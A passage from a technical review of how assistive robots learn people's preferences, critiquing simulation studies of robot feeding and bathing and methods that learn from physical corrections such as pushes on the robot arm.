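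Both programs maximised the sum of the task reward and the preference reward. This assumes away the observation-misalignment problem, because $R_{\text{robot}} = R_{\text{person}}$ from the start. The robot never saw the reward formula, but after every step it received a score, which a spill or a hard push lowered by exactly as much as the person minded. A robot in someone's kitchen receives no such score. Every simulated person also had the same weights, so the robot had no individual differences to learn.

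That was reasonable for a benchmark meant to test whether robots could learn these tasks while respecting a given set of preferences, but the benchmark provides little evidence that a robot could work out what someone likes.

### Taking the preferences away from the robot

Qin and colleagues use the same simulator but give the two programs different rewards. The person's program still maximises task plus preference, while the robot starts with the task reward alone. They keep three of the seven costs, and vary the weights to create different people:

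| Setting | Force away from the target | Force above 10 N | Spilled particle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 10 |

Qin and colleagues report using four preference settings and describe settings 1 to 4. Setting 0 is the Assistive Gym default. A simulated patient with setting 2 strongly dislikes force, one with setting 3 minds everything a tenth as much as the default patient, and one with setting 4 mostly dislikes spills.

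They call the problem a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, in which two agents act at the same time on separate observations. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) explains that, strictly, this model gives both agents the same reward. With two different rewards, the problem becomes a game. Each program learns a good response to the other's current behaviour, and no single score ranks the pairs of programs.

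The robot has two modules to make up for what it can't observe. One predicts how the person will move, and the other estimates the person's weights.

### Predicting the next second

The *anticipation module* takes the recent joint positions of the robot and the person, and predicts the person's joint positions over the next $k$ steps:

$$\hat p_H^{\,t,\,t+k} = \mathcal{M}\big(p_R^{\,t-k,\,t},\; p_H^{\,t-k,\,t}\big)$$

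Training reduces the squared error between the predicted and actual positions. The robot's policy then uses the prediction alongside its ordinary observations. The module predicts 10 steps (one second) ahead for the first 50 steps, then 8 steps ahead until step 100 and 5 after that. While the spoon is far away, the robot has to aim for where the mouth will be, but close to the mouth it needs only small corrections.

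The module doesn't need the person's preferences to predict their movement. A second later the robot can observe where the head went and correct its predictions, but it can never observe the true weight the person puts on spills. *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks*, another simulation study, also supports predicting movement. It tested robots with unfamiliar simulated partners and found that methods that work for robots acting alone do poorly in assistance. Robots did better when they learned from the history of the interaction. Training them to predict the person's actions also let them keep adjusting after they met a new partner.

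### Estimating weights from training runs

The *utility module* asks the person nothing. It takes trajectories that the two programs have recently produced in training and calculates their features: spills, misplaced force and high force. It then draws samples of possible weights from the unit ball, favouring those that fit the trajectories, and blends the result with earlier estimates. The robot adds the estimated preference reward to its own:

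$$r_R(\xi) = r_{\text{task}} + \hat r_{\text{pref}}, \qquad \hat r_{\text{pref}} = \phi_{\text{pref}}(\xi; \hat w_H)$$

where $\hat w_H$ is the estimate of the person's weights. The two programs behave erratically at the start of training and more consistently later on, so Qin and colleagues expect later trajectories to be better evidence of what the person wants.

Training adds the estimated preference reward only once the robot succeeds at the task often enough, and adjusts the reward's size to the latest success rate. Otherwise, a robot that has not yet learned to feed anyone could avoid every penalty by staying away from the person. This rule is useful in training but would be a bad one near a real person, because the robot would give the least weight to force when it was failing most.

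Qin and colleagues call the stored trajectories demonstrations. In the demonstrations used by Palan and colleagues, a person steered the whole arm, but here the robot moves the spoon and the simulated person moves only the head. A trial may end without a spill because the person leaned in or because the robot held the spoon level. The estimation formula doesn't separate the two, so the robot's own skill counts as evidence of what the person likes. Each estimate also affects the next, because a robot that has inferred that the person dislikes force will press more lightly, and its next estimate will be based on those lighter trajectories.

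### The printed equations do not fit together

Qin and colleagues give three formulas for the estimate, numbered 8 to 10 in their paper. Equation 8 scores the weights at training stage $t$:

$$P(\hat w_H \mid \xi^D, t) = \exp\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} \phi_{\text{pref}}(\xi_j)\Big)$$

The weights don't appear on the right-hand side. The natural repair is to read $\phi_{\text{pref}}(\xi_j)$ as $w \cdot \Phi(\xi_j)$, which gives the DemPref update with a rationality parameter of 1. Equation 9 is meant to blend this with earlier estimates:

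$$P(\hat w_H \mid \xi^D) = \lim_{t \to \infty}\Big(\gamma \exp\Big(\sum_{j} \phi_{\text{pref}}(\xi_j)\Big) + (1-\gamma)\,P(\hat w_H \mid \xi^D, t)\Big)$$

But by equation 8, the last term is the same exponential again. Calling it $E$, the bracket is $\gamma E + (1-\gamma)E = E$, so $\gamma$ cancels and no blending takes place. The intended rule was probably

$$P_t = \gamma E_t + (1-\gamma)\,P_{t-1}$$

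where $P_{t-1}$ is the previous estimate. In this version $\gamma = 1$ would discard the past. In their experiment on blending, however, a ratio of 0 discards the past, so that ratio seems to correspond to $1-\gamma$.

Equation 10, which they call the specific update formula, is

$$f(w) = -\log\Big(\sum e^{w} + \Phi(\xi^D)\,w\Big)$$

It should equal the logarithm of equation 8, which is $w \cdot \sum_j \Phi(\xi_j)$, but it is a different function and is undefined for some ordinary inputs. For example, if spills are the only feature, the robot spilled three particles (a feature value of −3), and the candidate weight is 1, then the bracket is $e^1 - 3 = -0.28$, which has no real logarithm.

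Like DemPref, Equation 8 leaves out the normaliser, and here the effect is severe because every feature is a penalty. In the same example, a weight of 1 (the person dislikes spills) scores $e^{-3}$ and a weight of −1 (the person likes them) scores $e^{3}$. The formula therefore favours the conclusion that the person likes spills by about 400 to 1, simply because some food fell. In the experiments, the robots spilled less with the utility module than without it, so the software probably differs from the printed equation.

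The estimate must also have the right length, because Qin and colleagues add it to a task reward with a fixed scale. DemPref can limit the weights to a length of 1 because it only has to rank trajectories. In settings 1 and 4, the true weights have a length of about 10, and in setting 2 about 5. Suppose a faster approach earns 5 more points of task reward but spills one more particle. A person with setting 1 loses 10 points from the spill and is worse off by 5. If the robot's estimate has exactly the right direction but a length of 1, the robot subtracts only 1 point for the spill and rates the faster approach as better by 4.

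### Results in feeding, drinking and bathing

The main results are for a Sawyer arm feeding simulated people, averaged over four preference settings. "Human reward" is the person's true total reward, including the part hidden from the robot.

| Robot | Human reward | Spill penalty | Misplaced force | High force | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, task reward only | 109.1 | −2.67 | −1.42 | −4.65 | 98.8% |
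| PPO, shared reward | 116.0 | −0.41 | −0.76 | −2.10 | 100% |
| Anticipation module only | 118.2 | −2.90 | −0.69 | −4.64 | 98.8% |
| Both modules | 118.7 | −0.65 | −0.47 | −0.32 | 100% |

Hiding the preferences accounts for the 7-point gap between the two PPO robots. The task-only robot almost always delivered the food, so its success rate alone would not have shown most of the difference. Two other learning algorithms did worse than PPO here. TD3 scored 87.1, and MADDPG, which is designed for several agents, completed only 2.5 percent of trials.

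Surprisingly, the robot that guesses the preferences beat the one that receives them in its reward. Qin and colleagues think their method wins because it models the person's behaviour explicitly. That is plausible, but the shared-reward robot had no anticipation module, and that module alone was enough to beat it. A fair comparison would give the shared-reward robot the module too.

The other experiments compare the full system with task-only PPO on more tasks and robots. Rewards for different tasks are on different scales.

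| Robot and task | Reward, PPO | Reward, both modules | Success, PPO | Success, both modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sawyer, feeding | 99.3 | 108.1 | 95% | 100% |
| Jaco, feeding | 84.2 | 111.1 | 85% | 100% |
| PR2, feeding | 88.9 | 92.0 | 90% | 100% |
| Baxter, feeding | 104.8 | 115.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Sawyer, drinking | 344.2 | 415.4 | 90% | 100% |
| Sawyer, bed bathing | 123.6 | 148.6 | 15% | 60% |

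The full system had the higher reward in every comparison, though the margin on the PR2 was small. It also reduced spills and high force wherever the comparison system had any. On the Sawyer and the PR2, misplaced force during feeding was slightly worse with the full system. The full system's feeding score on the Sawyer was 108.1 in these tests and 118.7 in the main results, presumably because these tests used a single preference setting. Qin and colleagues do not say which setting they used.

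Success rates in these tests are all multiples of 5 percent, which suggests 20 trials per condition. The spill penalties are all multiples of 0.5, which would fit a penalty of 10 per spilled particle, averaged over 20 trials. If so, the Sawyer spilled 11 particles in 20 feeding trials with PPO and 4 with both modules. For drinking, the counts would be 106 and 33, which is much stronger evidence of a difference.

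Bed bathing shows the largest change in success. With 20 trials each, it would be 12 successes against 3, a difference that chance in the trials alone would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.008, Fisher's exact test). But reinforcement learning results can vary considerably when training is repeated from another random start, and the tables include no measure of that variation. Erickson and colleagues trained each of their policies three times and kept the best. The standard for success is also modest if Qin and colleagues kept the simulator's usual one, which requires the robot to wipe at least 30 percent of the markers on one arm.

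### What the utility module added

In feeding, the anticipation module, which predicts movement, raised the human reward from 109.1 to 118.2. The utility module added only another 0.4, but it cut the spill penalty from 2.90 to 0.65 and the high-force penalty from 4.64 to 0.32.

If the penalty columns show what the simulator subtracts from the person's reward, the task part of the reward must have fallen by about 6.3 points, because the three penalties together shrank by 6.8 while the total rose by 0.4. The robot may have approached more slowly, for example. By the simulated person's own utility function, the gentler service was only slightly better overall.

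The high-force figures also need careful reading, because they may mix sums and averages. For the same task-only baseline, Qin and colleagues report a high-force penalty of −4.645 in their main table and −18.581 in the table on removing modules. The second number is four times the first, so it is probably a sum over the four settings, while the first is an average. If the −4.64 for the robot with only the anticipation module is also a sum, its average is −1.16. The utility module would then have cut the penalty from 1.16 to 0.32, a much smaller improvement than a cut from 4.64.

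Another experiment varied how much of its earlier estimates the robot keeps. Human reward was 103.7 when it kept none, 111.0 at a ratio of 0.1, 108.1 at 0.3 and 113.7 at 0.5. Keeping some of the earlier estimates was better than keeping none, but reward did not rise steadily with the ratio. The 0.5 ratio had the highest reward but also the worst high-force penalty, and 0.1 had the most spills. Because the differences are so irregular, choosing a ratio would require several training runs at each one.

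### A careful robot or a personal one?

The experiments support the claim that the full system serves these simulated people better than a robot with only the task reward, but they don't show that the system learned what each person wanted.

All the simulated people dislike the same three things, and the robot is given that list. Any robot with a moderate penalty on spills and force would probably suit all of them better than one with no penalty. To show that the estimates are personal, Qin and colleagues could have compared their system with a robot that uses the same fixed weights for everyone. They could also have swapped the estimates, using weights learned from the person who hates force to serve the person who hates spills. If the swap made no difference, the benefit would have come from general caution.

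The most direct check would compare the estimated weights with the true ones. Qin and colleagues don't report this comparison, though it would have taken almost no extra work because they chose the true weights themselves. Palan and colleagues made it for their simulated users. Researchers can make it even with real people if they assign the goals. In *CRED* (2026), participants compared robot trajectories under instructions that defined a true reward, and the researchers then measured how well the learned reward correlated with it. On a tabletop task, the median correlation was 0.97 for their method, against 0.75 and 0.51 for two others.

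The estimated reward also has the same three features as the true one, whereas a real person may care about something the designers did not include as a feature.

The simulated person is also quite different from someone meeting a robot for the first time, because it is a program that trains alongside the robot for the whole run, and each adapts to the other. Erickson and colleagues trained every policy on 50,000 trials, which would take a real person more than 11 days of non-stop assistance. In Qin and colleagues' feeding experiments, the learning happened during training, which took about 12 hours of computing per experiment, although they describe their method as inferring the utility function "on the fly".

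Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they worked mainly in simulation. In their preprint, they claimed better "user satisfaction", but in the abstract of the 2025 journal version, they claim better "human preference alignment in simulated environments". The later wording is more accurate, although "alignment" still suggests a match that they did not measure.

### Real people in the simulator

*Assistive VR Gym* (Erickson, Gu and Kemp, 2020) replaced the simulated people with real ones. Eight able-bodied adults aged 19 to 24 wore virtual-reality headsets and sat in a real wheelchair or lay on a real bed while a virtual robot tried to feed, scratch or wash them. A virtual washcloth exerts no pressure, so the study tested whether the robots could do the tasks, not how the contact felt.

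With the original policies from Assistive Gym, the Jaco's average success rate was 46 percent with simulated people and 16 percent with real ones. With real people, it failed every time at drinking, scratching and bathing. In one scratching trial, it moved behind the wheelchair instead of towards the itch. The PR2 did about equally well with both groups, averaging 46 percent with simulated people and 50 percent with real ones, but it also failed every bathing trial with real people.

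The main causes were that all simulated men had the same torso height, as did all simulated women, and that their waists never bent, whereas real people differed in height and leaned. Erickson and colleagues varied the simulated torso height and waist angle and retrained the robots. With real people, the Jaco's success rate rose to 37 percent and the PR2's to 55 percent, and participants rated the new policies as significantly more successful, comfortable and safe.

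In simulation, however, the old and new policies had seemed about equally good. A test on simulated people cannot reveal an error that was also present in training. The error here was in posture, which anyone can check with a tape measure and a camera, but a wrong assumption about what people like would be harder to find.

These robots had trained with people who held still, so the study provides little evidence about joint training. Joint training has its own weakness, because two programs can develop habits that only they share. Hinckeldey and colleagues trained hundreds of simulated people, each with its own robot, and then mixed up the pairs. Some combinations failed, and one simulated person did well only with the robot it had trained with.

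### New partners with new preferences

*Assistax* is a faster successor to Assistive Gym with five similar tasks. A training run that takes over 8 hours in the older simulator takes about 20 minutes. Hinckeldey and colleagues also describe preferences in a more realistic way. Their simulated people don't simply want less force. Each has a preferred range, with the full reward inside it and less outside:

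$$\text{Pref}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & x_{\min} \le x \le x_{\max} \\ \exp\!\big(-\tfrac{(x-c)^2}{2h^2}\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the middle of the range and $h$ is half its width. The default range for force is 1.5 to 3.5 newtons, so a touch can be too light as well as too hard. The reward changes abruptly at the edges of the range. It is 1 at 3.5 newtons but drops to 0.61 just above that, so a tiny change in force can matter a great deal to the simulated person, though it probably wouldn't to a real one. Speed has a similar range, and a penalty for repeatedly breaking and remaking contact discourages poking.

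The robot and the person again share the whole reward, and the robot also receives the person's preferences as seven extra numbers. Hinckeldey and colleagues therefore test whether a robot can serve people it hasn't trained with, not whether it can infer their preferences. They trained robots with 5 simulated people and tested them with 625 others. The robots did clearly worse with the new people, and almost all of the drop was in the preference reward.

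This was a deliberately hard test, because the five training partners were the ones who cared most about speed. The gap shrank considerably when the robots trained with more partners or with a random selection. Still, it shows that a robot must both know a person's preferences and have practised with people different enough for it to learn how to act on them. Qin and colleagues avoid this difficulty by training a new robot for each preference setting, which nobody could do for every real patient.

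Hinckeldey and colleagues warn that learned policies don't capture the full complexity of human behaviour. Their simulator is also fast partly because it models only rigid bodies. It leaves out soft skin and cloth, although softness affects how a given force feels.

### From the simulator to a real arm

The bed-bathing system from Madan and colleagues instead learns preferences from the person and uses simulation to work out how to satisfy them. When someone says that a contact hurts, the robot lowers its estimate of the comfortable force for that body part and moves away. Because lowering the force in one place can raise it in another, the robot then copies the current situation into a simulation and tests different orders of priority there rather than on the person. For example, it might put protecting the abdomen before protecting the shoulder, or either of them before keeping the sponge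 on its path. Once it finds an order that works, it returns to the person.

The robot still needs a starting guess. Madan and colleagues surveyed 98 people with an average age of 58, many of whom had disabilities or limited mobility, about where a robot may touch them. They combined the answers with published pain limits:

$$f^{\max}(b) = 0.7 \times f^{\text{pain}}(b) \times S(b)$$

where $S(b)$ is how often respondents chose body part $b$, divided by the figure for the most popular part. If the pain limit were 100 newtons and people chose the part half as often as the most popular one, the robot would start at 35 newtons. This errs on the side of caution, but it turns a question about *where* people accept touch into a number for *how hard* the touch may be. Someone may welcome help with a sore shoulder and still want a very light hand there.

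Eight people without visible mobility limitations then had a real robot arm wash them. Seven preferred this system to one that prioritized whichever body part was furthest over its limit. This is better evidence about comfort than a simulated reward, but the group was small and the system used spoken feedback, which Qin and colleagues set out to do without.

More recent work has focused on making the simulated person move realistically. *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (2026) trains a two-armed robot to help people stand up and to lift and transfer them, using a simulated person who actively cooperates. The researchers have begun testing the policies on a real robot. *GenPHRI* (2026) addresses the work of building the simulations. For each new request, someone has to choose the person's posture, arrange the scene and define how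 the robot should make contact, and that last step already involves a judgement about what good contact is.

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) used a large number of simulated people to train software assistants that offer help unasked, and found this useful but not a substitute for testing with real users. One reason is that real people often ignore a suggestion, and the assistant can't tell whether they disliked it, were distracted or hadn't yet decided what they wanted. The simulated patients in Assistive Gym are much easier to interpret because their training shapes every movement to increase a fixed reward, whereas a real person may turn away from the spoon just to look at the door.

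## Pushing the robot arm to correct it

A person who pushes a robot's arm is usually trying to change what it is doing. Most robots that work near people learn nothing from the push. They use *impedance control*, which makes the arm behave as if a spring tied it to its planned path. The arm gives way when pushed and returns to that path once the person lets go. If such a robot carries a mug too high, the person has to hold the arm down all the way across the table.

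Losey and colleagues instead treat the push as evidence about the person's hidden weights, an idea from their 2017 and 2018 papers that they extended in 2021. Their robot's arm also gives way, but the robot then updates its estimate of the weights, plans a new path and follows it for the rest of the same movement. The person decides when to give feedback, so the robot doesn't have to interrupt with questions as DemPref does.

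### From a push to new weights

In their model, the person's reward at each moment is

$$r = w \cdot \phi(x) - \lambda \lVert u_H \rVert^2$$

Here $\phi(x)$ lists the features of the robot's current state $x$, $u_H$ is the push, measured as the torques it produces at the joints, and $\lambda$ measures how much the person dislikes the effort of pushing. Because of this penalty, the best outcome is for the robot to do the task properly without anyone pushing it.

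The probability of a push follows the Boltzmann-rational model:

$$P(u_H \mid x, u_R; w) = \frac{\exp Q(x, u_R + u_H; w)}{\int \exp Q(x, u_R + \tilde u; w)\, d\tilde u}$$

where $u_R$ is the robot's own motor command. $Q$ is the total reward that follows if the arm moves under both forces and behaves ideally from then on. The choice set contains every push the person could have made. A robot can't compute this while someone's hand is on its arm, so Losey and colleagues make several approximations.

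The robot plans as if it will know the true weights a moment later. This lets it plan and learn separately, but it will never try out a movement just to see how the person reacts. It also keeps only its single best estimate of the weights, so it has no measure of its own uncertainty. And it compares whole trajectories instead of single actions. For that it needs to know which trajectory the person wanted, and it guesses by bending its planned trajectory $\xi_R$ in the direction of the push:

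$$\xi_H = \xi_R + \mu A^{-1} U_H$$

$U_H$ is the push at the moment it happened and zero at all other times. The matrix $A$ spreads the push's effect smoothly along the path while the ends stay fixed, and $\mu$ sets how far the path bends.

The last approximation concerns the normaliser, which would again be an integral over all trajectories. Losey and colleagues replace it with the score of the planned trajectory, which gives

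$$P(\xi_H \mid \xi_R, w) \approx \exp\Big(w \cdot \big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big) - \lambda \lVert \xi_H - \xi_R \rVert^2\Big)$$

This approximation is accurate when the planned trajectory is close to the best one for the weights being considered, so it is likely to be least accurate when the robot has the most to learn. But it uses only the difference between the planned and corrected trajectories, so it avoids a fault of DemPref's demonstration update, which depended on where a feature's scale placed zero.

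Suppose the robot's belief about the weights is a bell curve around its current estimate $\hat w$, with variance $\alpha$. The most probable new weights are then those that maximise

$$w \cdot \big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big) - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert w - \hat w \rVert^2$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives the update:

$$\hat w_{\text{new}} = \hat w + \alpha\big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

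When a push bends the path, each feature's weight rises or falls with the feature's value. The effort penalty drops out because it doesn't depend on $w$. A harder push bends the path further and changes the weights more, so someone with weak arms would teach the robot the same preference more slowly.

### A push that also tilts the mug

Suppose the robot tracks a mug's height above the table and its tilt, and uses $\alpha = 1$. It already avoids tilting the mug but gives height no weight. The person pushes the arm down, which lowers the height feature by 0.4. The wrist also turns a little, which raises tilt by 0.1.

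| | Height | Tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before the push | 0 | −0.3 |
| Change in features | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Weights after updating both | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Weights after updating height only | −0.4 | −0.3 |

Either way, the robot learns to carry the mug lower. But if it updates both weights, it also learns that tilt matters less, and after three such pushes it would no longer avoid spilling the drink. Losey and colleagues call this *unintended learning*. The person then has to push again to fix the tilt, and that push may disturb the height.

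One remedy for accidental changes is to assume that each push is meant to correct only one feature. Ideally, the robot would work out how its best trajectory would change if each feature's weight changed, then pick the weight whose effect best matched the push. That is too slow, so the robot updates the weight of the feature that the push changed most. This works only if the features have comparable scales and the accidental change is smaller than the intended one. If a push meant to correct height changes height by 0.1 and tilt by 0.4, the robot updates only the tilt weight and learns nothing about height.

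### Tests in simulation and on a real arm

Losey and colleagues first simulated a point that carried a cup across a flat scene. With only two candidate weights, they could also run a slower version that kept a full belief over them. The slower version's normalised *regret*, the reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour, was 0.55, against 0.62 for the fast version, so the approximations reduced performance only slightly in this small problem. The learning robot also did better than one that adopted the bent path as its new plan. It steered round a laptop unaided after four corrections, while the other needed more pushes and more effort from the person.

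Another simulated person meant to lower the cup but tended to pull it towards themselves by accident. On average, they had to correct the one-feature robot during 3.56 time steps and the robot that updated every weight during 5.24. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the two robots behaved identically.

Ten people then worked with a real JACO2 arm with seven joints. In three tasks, it carried a cup at a bad angle, too high above the table, or over a laptop. Participants corrected it both with learning and with ordinary impedance control, making two attempts at each task. With learning, they used less force and spent less time pushing, and the arm came closer to the desired behaviour (p < 0.0001 for all three). They also rated the two robots on scales from 1 to 7, where higher is better:

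| | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Took little effort to correct | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Was predictable | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The difference in predictability was not significant. One participant said that after a hard push the robot would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode", which fits an arm that has just replanned its path.

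In that study, the robot had only one weight to learn per task, so a push could not change the wrong one. A second study, with 12 people, compared updating every weight with updating one at a time. In one task, the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle.

When both weights were wrong, the one-feature robot learned more accurate weights (p < 0.0001). When only the height weight was wrong, overall accuracy did not differ significantly. In that task, the one-feature robot did better on the cup's angle but worse on its height, the only thing participants were trying to correct. Losey and colleagues do not explain why. Some pushes may have tilted the cup more than they lowered it, in which case the robot would have credited them to tilt.

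Participants thought the one-feature robot was better at updating what they meant to change (p = 0.031) and that they had to undo fewer mistakes (p < 0.01). But they did not spend less time or use less force correcting it, and they did not feel more successful as teachers.

The experimenters chose the goals, as in the DemPref study, so neither study shows how well its method would find a person's own preferences. The participants were aged 18 to 34, and nearly all had technical backgrounds.

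A few words from the person could settle which feature a push was about. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, have a language model read what the person says while pushing and mark the features it refers to. The robot then uses a large variance for the marked features and a tiny one for the rest:

$$\sigma_i^2 = \alpha\,(m_i + \varepsilon)$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for a marked feature and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. If the person says "lower" during a push that mostly tilts the mug, only the height weight can move much, so the robot avoids the mistake that the one-feature rule would make. The language model also suggests how far each weight should move, and the robot trusts the suggestion less when the words are vague. Abi Nader and colleagues report that this reduced the error in the learned weights by more than 70 percent compared with using pushes alone.

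### Several pushes with one purpose

The update above treats every push as separate evidence, which fails when a person can't fix everything at once. In an experiment from *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021), two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table, and the person can push only one arm at a time. The first push sends one arm the right way but stretches or squeezes the bag. The second moves the other arm to restore the bag's shape. A robot that interprets the first push without considering the second will infer that the person doesn't care about the bag.

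Li and colleagues score the whole sequence of $K$ pushes together:

$$D(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \delta^{K-i} R(\xi_H^i; w) - \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lVert u_H^i \rVert^2$$

Each push $u_H^i$ bends the path a little further, to $\xi_H^i$. The first sum adds up the rewards of the intermediate paths, with $\delta$ reducing the importance of earlier ones, and the second penalises effort. The probability of the sequence is approximately $\exp(D(w) - D^*(w))$, where $D^*(w)$ is the highest score possible with $K$ pushes if the person's true weights were $w$. The robot therefore treats the pushes as more probable under $w$ the closer they come to the best possible correction for those weights. Someone who didn't care about the bag would have had less reason to make the second push.

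Finding $D^*$ is slow because the robot has to search over both when and how to push. Li and colleagues run this search before the task starts, for a few candidate weights, so the robot only has to do a quick calculation during the task.

Nine people each corrected the two arms in five trials, and the robot had to identify which of three preferences each person had been assigned. It was right 82 percent of the time when it used the sequence of pushes, 53 percent when it used only the final path, and 31 percent when it treated the pushes as independent. Guessing would be right 33 percent of the time, so treating the pushes as independent gave the robot no useful information in this task. In a web study with 15 people, the final path alone was about as informative as the sequence when there was one robot to correct, but much less informative when there were two. The sequence seems to matter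 most when correcting one thing unavoidably makes another worse.

A robot can also learn from when a person intervenes. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 corrections that 120 people had made to a robot arm as it moved objects. They assumed that the person finds the robot's behaviour steadily worse until they intervene, and that the corrected path is better than the one it replaces. Comparisons from after the intervention were particularly useful for inferring the person's goal, while comparisons from before it were best for predicting when the person would intervene. Using both kinds of comparison worked well for both tasks.

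The learned values worked about as well for people whose corrections were not in the training data. This is useful for a new robot, but it suggests that the values reflect shared preferences more than individual ones. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the values to control a robot.

### When no available weight explains the push

All these methods assume that the person is correcting something on the robot's feature list. Suppose the robot tracks only the mug's height, and the person twists the robot's wrist to keep the mug upright. The twist also changes the mug's height slightly, so the robot updates the weight it gives to height, the only feature it has. The mug is still tilted, so the person twists again, and the robot wrongly updates that weight again.

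*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes how a robot can detect missing features by estimating the rationality parameter $\beta$ instead of fixing it in advance. If a person looks irrational under every set of weights the robot can represent, the robot's features probably leave out something the person cares about.

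For a push, the robot first works out how much its known features changed. It then finds the smallest push $u^*$ that would have changed them by the same amount, and compares the two:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\big(\lVert u_H\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\big)}$$

where $k$ is the number of directions in which a push can act. For example, take $k = 3$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. Someone pushes the mug down with a force of 5 units, when 4.9 would have lowered it just as far. Then $\hat\beta = 3/(25 - 24.01) \approx 3$, and height explains the push well. If someone twists the wrist with the same force, and a push of 1 unit would have changed the height by as much, $\hat\beta = 3/(25 - 1) \approx 0.13$. Nobody who wanted to change the height would have gone about it that way.

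To learn which values count as low, Bobu and colleagues collected pushes from 12 people whom they had told what to correct. The robot can then turn $\hat\beta$ into a probability $p$ that its features explain a new push, which also takes account of how well the new weights fit. The update becomes

$$\hat w_{\text{new}} = \hat w + \alpha\, p\,\big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

With $p = 1$, this is the rule of Losey and colleagues, and with $p = 0$, the robot learns nothing from the push. (Bobu and colleagues minimise a cost, so their own formula has a minus sign.)

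In a test with another 12 people and a JACO arm, the new rule brought the robot's behaviour closer to the target than the old rule did when participants corrected a feature the robot lacked (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, the two rules did not differ significantly. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the new rule, but they did not feel that the robot understood them better or completed the task better. That makes sense, because a robot that recognises that it can't explain a push still doesn't know what the person wanted.

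The test can also fail to detect a missing feature. In a related experiment with demonstrations, people moved a cup while keeping it away from their own body, but the robot had no feature for distance from the body. It did have one for distance from a laptop, and from one starting position, some of the paths also stayed well clear of the laptop. The robot inferred with high confidence that these people were keeping the cup away from the laptop. Adding more features makes such false explanations more likely, and the robot then needs more varied evidence to rule them out. A low $\hat\beta$ also doesn't prove that a feature is missing, since the person may push in a way that the Boltzmann-rational model doesn't describe.

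Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot sharing a task with someone could stop and ask for clarification, while an assistive robot that gets occasional corrections could discard the ones it can't explain and carry on. For a robot holding a fork near someone's face, discarding them seems the wrong default. The robot is right not to change the weights, but the push still indicates that something is wrong, so the robot should give way, stop and ask.

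The robot can ask a precise question only about a feature it already has. If the feature is missing, the person has to supply it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) deals with the easier case, where the robot has the feature. The robot looks for features that varied a lot across a person's demonstrations, which could mean that the person doesn't care about them or was busy with something else. It then says, for instance, that it is unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations with that in mind. In simulation and in a study with a real arm, this recovered people's rewards better than random questions did.

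### Teaching the robot a new feature

In a 2021 method called Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), a person teaches the robot a missing feature by moving the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from above a laptop to the far side of the table. A neural network then learns a feature that falls steadily along each of these *traces*. This takes much less data than full demonstrations because the person teaches one feature at a time.

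A trace can still be ambiguous. If a cup is next to the laptop, moving the arm away from one also moves it away from the other. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the person changes the scene instead. The robot repeats the same movement while the person moves objects around, usually in a virtual scene, until the movement is acceptable. Since the arm's path stays the same, only the moved objects can explain the improvement.

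They tested this with a laptop that the robot should avoid, next to a cup that it could ignore. None of their models could use traces of the arm's movement to tell the two objects apart. When the laptop moved instead of the arm, the model that described each object by its position relative to the gripper learned roughly the right feature. Two other models, which inferred the relations between objects, marked too wide an area as off limits. But those two were better at learning that the robot needs to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup.

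Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves and have not yet tested whether other people find scene edits natural. They also specified by hand the attributes, such as "open", "fragile" and "hot", that the models use to build a feature. A robot without the attribute "hot" could not learn from these edits to keep hot drinks away from someone.

The person can also name the feature. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, in which a language model edits the robot's feature list after each spoken correction. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model writes code for a new feature, distance to the laptop. It then broadens that feature to cover all electronics and removes features that no longer seem relevant, such as distance to a bowl. The robot still learns the weights from demonstrations.

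The tests suggest that adding features is not enough. An earlier method that could only add features scored 1.00 when a feature was missing but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible behaviour) to 1 (the best). FLEX did better overall than the methods it was compared with, including in a study with real people's corrections. But broadening a feature involves a guess about the person. Someone who wants coffee kept away from a laptop may not mind it passing over a pocket calculator, in which case a robot that steers around both will need another correction.

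## Making pizza together: learning from the person's own actions

Answering a robot's questions, giving it demonstrations and pushing its arm all take attention, and people have less to spare when they are busy with their own part of a job. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon, a roboticist at Yale University, describes a study in which people played Space Invaders alongside a small humanoid robot. They could tell the robot whether it was helping well, but gave little feedback because they were concentrating on the game.

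A person gives *explicit* feedback on purpose, for example by pressing a button. *Implicit* feedback is behaviour that reveals something about what the person wants, even though it isn't meant to teach the robot anything. In Candon's example, someone who sets aside an object that the robot has just handed them probably doesn't need it yet.

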